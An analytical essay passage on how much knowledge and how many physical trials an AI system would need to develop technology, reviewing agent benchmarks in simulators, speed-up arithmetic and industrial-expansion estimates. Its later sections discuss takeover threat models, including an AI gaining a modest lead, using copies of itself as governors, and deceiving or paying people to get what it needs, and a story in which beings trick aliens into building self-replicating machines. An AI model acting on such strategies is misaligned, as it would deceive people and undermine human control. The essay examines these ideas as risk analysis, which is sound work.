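Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. EvoTest is a method that rewrites the model's instructions after each attempt. Claude Opus 5 scored about 94 in one harness and 32 in the other, so a low score here may be a poor measure of what a model could do with better software. GPT-6 Astra did poorly at GemForge but scored the full 100 in all three trials of a similar game about chemical reactions, so one recipe game is not enough to judge a model by.

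Agents often stopped exploring too soon. In one run with EvoTest, Claude Opus 5 combined jade with opal and got slag. Its rewritten instructions then prohibited combining gems of that grade or the next one up, which ruled out recipes it had never tried. In the earlier search calculation, a builder rules out an option only after testing it. The agent finished with 83 of a possible 791 points.

Across all 20 games, the best human player of each game scored 84.3 on average, and the best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored 81.8. This comparison favors people, because it uses the best score among 21 to 30 college students but an agent's average over three trials. The average student scored 43.6, and 30 of the 31 combinations of model and software that Li and colleagues tested scored higher. The students weren't allowed to write programs, though, and doing so helped some agents a lot. Still,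 the claim about general knowledge is about capable people, not the best player of each game, and by that standard the agents did very well.

### Noticing that something is odd

Players of these games know there are rules to find, but inventors often don't. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the inventor's situation in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* Their test, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with a few balls and boxes and asks it only to explore freely and report what it learns. The room has 15 versions. One has normal physics, and each of the other 14 changes one law. In one altered version, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, a force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing anything switches the force off for ten units of time.

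The model has up to 100 turns to push, throw, hold and release things, or to wait. It can also design instruments from solid pieces, hinges and springs. A second model checks that each instrument is physically possible before it appears in the room. GPT-6 Astra, for example, built a flat weighing platform, then added walls because the red ball had drifted off.

A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly, including when the law applies, and the model's own experiments supported it. GPT-6 Astra managed this in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did. One difference was how the models reacted to surprises. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the red ball start moving again and carried on with the tests it had planned. GPT-6 Astra saw a similar restart, investigated it before continuing with its plan, and worked out the law.

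The zeros partly reflect a strict standard. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but the judge decided that none of its reports had enough evidence. The judge accepted the evidence in nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's reports, but only 19% of them contained the whole law. One showed that the red balls in the room attract each other, which many people would call a discovery, but it didn't show how the force changes with distance.

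The judge was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, and the two models that scored highest for evidence were also OpenAI's. That may be a coincidence, but a judge from another company would have been a useful check. Nobody tested people in the rooms, so it is unclear how a physics student would do.

Yang and colleagues also varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra. When they told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs. When they took away the instruments, it succeeded in 2. With numbers this small, either difference could be due to chance. Raising the limit to 500 turns made no difference because the model stopped after about 40. It also failed completely in three harder rooms, where the altered laws had extra conditions or two laws operated at once.

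Models can also infer laws that don't exist. In the normal room, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming an altered law or explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. One model concluded that a grey floor tile was slippery because a ball had travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it.

### Good predictions from a bad theory

Memory becomes a problem again when the data come from the real world. Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, built DiscoPER, a system that searches wildlife records for patterns without a set question. It writes a statistical test for each idea and keeps the idea only if it also holds in data it had set aside. Every few rounds it reviews what it has found and decides where to look next. It recovered 8 of 9 patterns that ecologists had already published.

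The language model inside the system may have read about those patterns. The statistical tests should stop it from reporting a remembered pattern that the data contradict, but it can still use its memory to choose what to test. Researchers can check for this by reversing some of the relationships in the data. A system that learns from the data should then report the reversed pattern, while one that relies on memory will keep looking for the published one.

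In the MIT study of simulated orbits, Vafa, Mullainathan and their colleagues looked for a different weakness. They trained a model on the paths of planets in a very large number of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately. To find out whether it had learned gravity, they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they found made no physical sense, and a different sample of solar systems produced a different formula.

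A builder can do a lot with predictions like these, as the Hadza bow makers show. But the predictions are less reliable for things outside the range of past experience, such as a much larger bow. The orbit model is also a poor stand-in for today's agents, because it could only learn from the data it was given and could not run an experiment that would have shown its formula to be wrong.

### From a rule to a working circuit

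In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Minecraft, a game of blocks in which players can build circuits, to test whether agents could discover a rule and then apply it. For example, agents had to connect a button to a set of lamps so that the lamps all lit at once, or one after another with fixed delays.

A circuit for four lamps is easy to build, but a big circuit needs repeaters because a signal starts at strength 15 and loses one unit per block of wire. Repeaters restore the signal, but they pass it in only one direction and delay it slightly, which can spoil the timing. An agent could test each circuit up to 50 times and apply what it had learned to harder tasks. The table shows how many of the 25 tasks each of the three best-known models solved, averaged over eight runs.

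| Help | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| Hints about what to investigate | 52.5% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| Hints and a "scientist" agent | 64.0% | 60.0% | 59.0% |

The hints named a topic, such as the direction of signal flow, but not the answer. They doubled the success rate, so the agents could often find and use a missing fact once they knew it was missing. This fits the view that people who rebuild a technology have a big advantage over its inventors, because even if they remember a machine only vaguely, they know some of the right questions to ask.

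The "scientist" was a second agent that ran controlled experiments, repeated each one three times and wrote up the results for the first. It added another 9 to 13 points, though some of this gain could have come from the basic Minecraft guide it was also given. Gemini 3 Pro solved 58% of the tasks when the scientist's notes were free-form summaries, and 64% when each entry gave a claim, the evidence, its limits and an example.

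Even with all this help, no model solved any of the hardest fifth of the tasks, so a score of 64% overall means solving 80% of the rest. In one failed circuit, backwards repeaters cut off 24 of 32 lamps. Other circuits looked right but did not work because the wires were connected incorrectly. An agent can tell from a dark lamp that something is wrong, but not which block caused the fault.

The test used Minecraft's normal rules, which must have been in the models' training data, so the models scored poorly without help even though they could draw on memory as well as experiment. However, these models date from late 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

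### Machines from standard parts

Habryka wanted to test his bicycle in modelling software instead of building a prototype. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind with a better simulator, where machines move, tip over and break. The simulator, BesiegeField, is based on Besiege, a game about building machines. A language model is given a task, such as throwing a boulder as far as possible, and a set of 27 parts that includes blocks, wheels, hinges, springs and weights. It writes a program that attaches the parts one at a time. The simulator switches on any powered parts at fixed times, so the model designs the machine but doesn't steer it.

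In the most elaborate version, one agent divides the machine into sections, others build them, and an inspector looks for mistakes. The machine then goes through repeated simulated tests and revisions. Most of the models date from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest. The table also includes an experienced player of the game for comparison.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, average | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best | Experienced player, average |
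|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a weight, successes out of 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Jumping obstacles, successes out of 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Carrying a stone, distance | 32.6 | 45.8 | 88.8 |
| Flying, height | 30.5 | 38.5 | 256.2 |

Gemini's catapults threw the boulder an average of 8.5 units at first and 15.7 after feedback from simulated trials. A newer coding agent, Codex 5.5, built much better vehicles than Gemini but much worse catapults. Its best throw was 6.6 units, compared with 5.7 for a program that put parts together at random.

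The models' written plans often described a sensible catapult with an arm, a pivot and a counterweight, but the models then attached the arm to the wrong block or turned a part the wrong way. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini's plans to other models, the machines looked more like the intended design and often worked better, but precise assembly was still difficult. Cortés's men had the same trouble with their trebuchet. This is more evidence against the 2020 thread's 99% estimate for people who roughly remember a machine.

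Some of the difficulty came from the format. Zhang and colleagues also asked five models to give the position of every part as coordinates, and three of them produced no valid machine in eight attempts. The same three models produced three, four and eight valid machines when they could instead name the part and the face to attach to. People don't normally build by writing down coordinates, so a model's failure in a simulator can make it seem to understand less than it does.

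Fifty-seven people, most with no special training, also tried the throwing or carrying task in sessions of about an hour and a half. They beat the AI agents at throwing and, on average, did about as well at carrying. They were more willing to scrap a design and start again, whereas the agents tended to keep adjusting their first idea. An agent that makes only small changes can get stuck, like the builder who tries a chain drive and a smaller wheel separately and rejects both.

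About half of these people first read a design explanation written by a language model. They then mentioned fewer kinds of machine than the others did, an average of 1.55 compared with 2.18. A partial explanation seems to have narrowed their search, as it did for the students who inherited an incomplete theory of the rolling wheel.

### What the simulators provide

None of these studies goes beyond level two of the claim, a design that would work. In BesiegeField, the agent chooses from a stock of parts, which is a bit like level three, a build from shop materials, but the software does all the building.

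| Study | Nearest level | What the agent gets for free |
|---|---|---|
| BesiegeField | Two | Perfect parts that attach exactly where the program says |
| Minecraft circuits | Two | Identical blocks and wire that always behaves the same way |
| LongChang | Two, for the instruments | Pieces of any shape, in any quantity, with exact readings |
| GemForge | Two at most | A list of possible actions and recipes that never vary |
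| Thin-film reactor | Two at most | A working reactor, sensors and pure chemicals |
| Wildlife records and orbits | None | Data that somebody else collected or simulated |

Every part in BesiegeField is perfectly made, so agents don't have to worry about tolerances, the small errors in size that a machine can stand, as a real builder would. Simulated parts may break under load, but they don't wear out, so a bearing that would fail after a month passes the test. They are also always available, unlike the nickel for Thwaites's toaster. The agents need no manual skill either, since they can't make mistakes such as riveting a chain too tightly.

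Simulated trials also take very little time and material. The Minecraft agents could test each circuit 50 times, whereas 50 firings of Saga's furnace would have taken at least 4,000 hours and about 150 tonnes of charcoal. An agent that needs dozens of attempts to get a simple circuit right would use a great deal of time and fuel in a real foundry.

Simulators can also make the task harder. Most of the BesiegeField agents couldn't look at their machines and relied on written summaries of what happened. A person in a workshop can see that a wheel is crooked or feel that it is loose. When Codex could look at pictures of its catapults, its average throw rose from 1.4 to 5.9 units, although the comparison covers only a handful of machines.

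### Real equipment

Language models have also worked with real laboratories. Zhao and colleagues mention Coscientist, which plans chemical syntheses and runs them on laboratory equipment, and Robin, which found a possible new treatment through several rounds of experiments, with people doing the bench work. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 system that pursued its own research questions on a real optical platform. Another 2026 project had language models propose layouts for physics detectors, which counts as level two unless someone builds one of the detectors.

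Systems like these have to cope with noise, impurities and instruments that drift, so their successes are better evidence that AI can learn from physical experiments than any game score is. But people had built the equipment, set it up and stocked it with chemicals, and the apparatus is most of the problem in rebuilding technology. Sugitani's task was much harder because he started without a working furnace or a Dutch crew.

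An agent without a body can have a person do the physical work, as Robin did. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a trained technician fills in whatever the written instructions leave out. If the instructions say to tighten a nut, for example, the technician already knows how tight.

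## How much knowledge would an AI system need to develop technology on its own?

A person sent back to 1200 could build things by hand but would have no modern books to consult. Current AI models are closer to the opposite situation, because they were trained on much of what people have written down. That includes bicycle manuals, so they don't have to work out that spokes need to be tight. They may still lack tacit knowledge, unpublished details, tools, and the results of experiments that nobody has run.

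| What an AI system may lack | Example | How it could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | How hard to strike a rivet so that the chain still bends | Hire skilled workers, or practise with a robot |
| Unpublished detail | The short wires in a TEA laser, before anyone knew they mattered | Study a working device, or find the detail by experiment |
| Tools and materials | Ball bearings, pure silicon | Buy them, or build the whole tool chain |
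| New results | Whether a new alloy cracks after ten years of use | Run the test, or find a faster one that predicts the result |

The answer depends heavily on whether "on its own" rules out using the existing economy. Unlike someone in the year 1200, an AI system today could buy ball bearings and pay people for the skills it lacks, so it would need only the knowledge that nobody will sell it. If it had to manage without people, it would need to know every step of every tool chain, including steps that workers consider too obvious to write down.

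### How much can a reasoner learn from very little data?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a well-known argument that an AI system would need little knowledge to develop technology on its own. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and people as capable as Einstein are common. Stars start to brighten or dim, one per second, in a pattern that carries about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half. People then have ten years to study this message before the next one arrives. After a few messages, they have worked out that they are seeing objects in a five-dimensional space and have good equations for how the objects move.

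The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim aliens, who are probably running the simulation that these people live in. The people get onto the aliens' internet and trick one of the aliens into mixing the contents of some vials, which produces tiny machines that build better machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

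Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. One more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. By that standard, 16 bits could pick out the one working design among the 65,536 (2¹⁶) in the earlier search example. But a builder who can test only whole machines gets far less than one bit per test. If a test succeeds with probability *p*, it provides on average

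−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. For a random first guess at the whole machine, *p* is 1/65,536 and the test provides about 0.0003 bits. If the builder can test one choice with four options separately, *p* is 1/4 and the test provides 0.8 bits, about 3,000 times as much. A clever reasoner can choose better tests, but can't get 0.8 bits from a test that only has 0.0003 to give.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes a similar objection about the apple. In Newton's theory, any two masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows them moving straight down, not towards each other. The attraction between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, this would move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's figure is less than a tenth of this because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect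 the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times as hard. To measure the attraction between objects in a room, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly about what the claim is. Yudkowsky wrote that relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", but titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would think it fairly likely. Yudkowsky's weaker claim may well be true, since a system could write down many possible theories before seeing any apples. It is also less useful, because building a machine requires knowing which theory is right. titotal agrees that an AI could find the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments, and that any real system would have more than a few pictures to work from.

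Even in the story, the people read the aliens' physics papers and use the aliens' laboratories. That is much closer to the position of a current AI system, which was trained on text that covers Newton's and Einstein's physics and does not need to deduce gravity from observation. Its problem is more often like that of the Iwami iron at Saga, where the general theory was available but nobody knew what was wrong with that particular metal.

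*Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI and cultural evolution, takes the argument about data further, claiming that any intelligence, human or artificial, depends on knowledge gained through trial and error and can't get far beyond it by thinking. AlphaGo Zero, an apparent counterexample, surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days because it could generate practically unlimited data by playing against itself. That was possible because Go is completely defined by its rules, whereas a foundry can't generate reliable data about its iron by imagining more firings.

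This seems right about new physical facts, but it overstates how closely an AI system resembles one person. According to the essay, an individual can hardly become much more intelligent than the surrounding culture, even over many lifetimes. But people have to sleep, specialise and die, and each new worker starts from childhood. A model can draw on the records of many trades at once, and its developers can copy whatever it learns. Copies are less useful for producing new ideas, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

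### What more intelligence can't speed up

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests thinking about intelligence as economists think about land or labour, by asking how much an extra amount helps when other things stay fixed. He describes several limits on how much extra intelligence can help. Some experiments have to wait for cells or animals to grow. Data in particle physics is scarce because it comes from enormous machines. Laws, and people's reluctance to change their habits, can delay a technology that already works. Some systems are chaotic and therefore hard to predict, and some things are impossible because they would break the laws of physics.

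Chaos limits prediction because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days and the forecast is useful for ten. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because the errors would need about ten more doublings to reach the same size. The true gain would be smaller, since tiny errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. No amount of intelligence removes this limit, but engineers can often avoid it by building things that don't need the prediction, such as a self-stable bicycle that recovers from an unforeseen gust of wind.

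The amount of computation required is a bigger problem for someone who wants to replace experiments with calculation. An exact description of *n* interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty particles need about 10¹⁵ numbers, and each extra particle doubles that. Chemists use approximations, many of them very good, but they may have to make the material to find out whether an approximation was good enough.

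Amodei expects AI to get around many of the limits over time, for example through better experimental methods. According to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), he estimates that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. MIT FutureTech agrees that AI will speed up research but is ambivalent about claims of such a large speedup.

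### Faster thinking and fewer trials

A simple calculation shows what a tenfold speed-up requires. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, and physical work shrinks to a fraction *r* of what it was, the whole project becomes

1 / (*f*/*s* + (1 − *f*) × *r*)

times faster. Suppose a project is half thinking and half physical work.

| Thinking | Physical trials | Overall speed-up |
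|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | The same number | 1.8 times |
| Instant | The same number | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | Half as many | 3.3 times |
| Instant | Half as many | 4 times |
| 10 times faster | One tenth as many | 10 times |

In a project split evenly between thinking and physical trials, once thinking is ten times faster, halving the trial time nearly doubles the overall speed, while making thinking instant adds little. To reach Amodei's tenfold figure, AI would have to cut the trial time by nine tenths too. A foundry depends even more on its trials. If physical work takes up 90% of the project, thinking ten times faster speeds it up by only 10%, but halving the trial time as well makes it 2.2 times as fast.

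The formula assumes that trials happen one after another and that thinking stops while they run. A rich laboratory could run twenty trials at once, and an AI system could invent a quicker test. But a system that thinks faster than it can experiment may spend most of its time waiting.

AI's value to a workshop therefore depends largely on how many trials it can save. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something close to this in software, using eight open-ended AI research problems on subjects such as choosing training data and modelling people's preferences. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt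 at each problem.

If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a given score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. It declined one of the eight problems, which barely affected the comparison. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

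If an AI system reduced the number of physical trials by the same factor, the half-and-half project would go 1/(0.05 + 0.5/2.3), or about 3.7, times as fast. The ends of the interval give 2.1 and 6.1. Saga's team made good iron on its fourteenth firing, so a team 2.3 times as efficient might have done so on its sixth or seventh.

There are good reasons to expect an AI system to do worse in a foundry. Scoring in TasteVal is reliable and usually takes under ten minutes, whereas two of Saga's guns burst years after the team had mastered the furnace. When Jaffe and Sherburn tried four of the problems without telling the models how they would be scored, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. However, the experts had been allowed to see their scores, and the drop could be due to chance. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the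 strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this. A foundry worker who skipped this step could mistake one lucky casting for a better method.

TasteVal also suggests that models are improving more in how quickly they reach good results than in how good their final results are. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, so this isn't evidence that the experts were more inventive. The lack of new components also matters less for reconstruction, where a working answer already exists, than for developing something new.

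These limits matter least in software research, because programs can be written without building physical equipment such as furnaces. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, its median date for superintelligent AI moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since real AI research uses far more than one chip and rarely has such clean scores. If progress did speed up in a similar way, an AI system could become much better at designing physical experiments before it had a better laboratory.

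### Where scientists are getting stuck

Scientists are already seeing some of this imbalance. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

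Checking the AI's work uses up some of the time it saves. According to Hall, 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. To check a prediction about a protein, for example, a laboratory has to make the protein. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that the tasks AI does less well still hold back discovery. Automated laboratories only partly help. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

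The survey collected impressions, so it can't show how much faster these scientists make discoveries. The extra ideas may still be useful even if the backlog grows, because a laboratory that can run ten experiments may do better by choosing from a hundred ideas than from twenty, provided it can tell which are promising.

Protein design shows how better choices can reduce the number of trials needed. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes a test in which Claude models designed proteins to stick to 15 target molecules. They succeeded with 14, and between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked. If one design in four works, independently of the others, a laboratory needs to make 11 for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 299 if one in a hundred works. But a laboratory can test many designs at the same time, so this may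 save more money than time. A protein that sticks to its target would also need much more development to become a drug.

Good predictions about proteins also depend on decades of laboratory work measuring the structures of more than 200,000 proteins. In a field without such data, an AI system would have to begin with more experiments.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for how much AI could accelerate different fields. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI abilities, and would increase at most 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical. On the simple formula above, a ceiling of 16 would mean that only about 6% of the work is physical. A field where half the work is physical would have a ceiling of two, unless AI also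 reduced the number of trials. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and they come from a company that sells AI.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. All of them had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they are not a neutral sample. Liao and colleagues also warn that gains in a few tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks stay slow.

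### How fast could AI expand industry?

An AI system could also speed up physical work by building more equipment. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and factories build robots that build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with current physical technology, such a system could copy itself about once a year. Later, much smaller machines might do so faster.

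Industry that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but only if every input keeps doubling too. Suppose 5% of the value of each new factory consists of parts that the factories can't make, such as chips, and that outside suppliers can provide $1 billion worth a year. The system can then build at most $20 billion worth of factories a year, however fast its robots work. Growth picks up again only when the factories can make the missing parts, so a few tools that are difficult to make could limit the growth of a very large economy.

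No one has built an industrial system that copies itself without people, so the one-year estimate is calculated rather than observed. The first stage is easier to believe, because AI can get the workers' tacit knowledge by employing them. Even at that stage, copying a factory is harder than copying a file, as the failure of the British furnaces at Kamaishi shows.

### Does an AI system need to be far ahead?

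The commenter in the 2020 thread who argued from past conquests thought that a would-be conqueror needs very little of this knowledge. In their view, a time traveller could take over the world without reaching twenty-first-century technology, by getting slightly ahead of their neighbours, conquering the region, and then using its army to go further. Only the best troops would need the better weapons. The commenter thought a modest lead would be enough for an advanced AI agent too.

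Another commenter doubted that such a conqueror could control the result. A king who appoints a governor to a distant colony roughly knows what the governor will do, because they grew up in the same culture. A time traveller's subordinates would not share the traveller's outlook. A subordinate told by letter to improve morale might execute people and display their heads at the city gate, and the traveller would find out months later. Others might sell the new technology to the traveller's enemies or start wars with each other.

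The first commenter agreed that an AI system would have these problems with its human subordinates, and expected some of them to rebel, but replied that European kings also had trouble controlling their governors and the people they colonised still lost. The doubter asked what "lost" means, since colonised peoples did not disappear and many later regained their independence. The first commenter cared about a large fall in people's influence over the future, such as 90%, even if the AI system that caused it later lost power to another. The commenter also expected the values of AI systems to differ from people's more than the colonisers' values differed from those of the colonised.

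The objection about subordinates is weaker for AI than for a king. An AI system could send instructions in seconds and use copies of itself as governors, though it would still have to manage any people it relied on. The argument's historical comparison is less secure. López built his ships with thousands of allied workers and salvaged parts, and smallpox struck Tenochtitlan before the siege. People also remember the small expeditions that conquered empires better than the ones that vanished.

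A modest lead is also harder to use if rivals can copy it or have similar AI systems. Still, the argument doesn't require an AI system to rebuild industry from nothing. If the system can get what it needs by persuading, paying or deceiving people, its lack of a tool chain offers little protection. Yudkowsky makes the same assumption in his story, where one of the aliens mixes the vials.

### What a bicycle test would change

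The most useful experiment for AI would compare people who try to build a bicycle with technical books to people who try without them. If the books made a big difference, that would suggest AI systems gain a lot from having read so much. If both groups failed in the same way, for example because nobody could make a decent joint, reading would matter less and an AI system would need manual skill. The experiment would also measure how many attempts people need when they reason from general knowledge, which is the most important number in the speed-up calculation.

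Asking for a drawing of a bicycle would be much less useful for predicting how well an AI system would do, because a current model can describe a bicycle from memory and the drawing would test recall. Having the model direct a helper who follows instructions literally would test whether written knowledge is enough to build a bicycle, but not whether the model could invent one.

A bicycle test also would not change the time it takes to grow cells, wear out a bearing or build a chip factory. A high pass rate would be a reason to expect that developing simple machines would take fewer trials, but only a weak reason to expect the same of making chips. A low pass rate in the workshop of 1200 would support Grace's doubts about a lone traveller. Because an AI system in the present could buy a bicycle instead of building one, a low pass rate would hardly affect the takeover argument.
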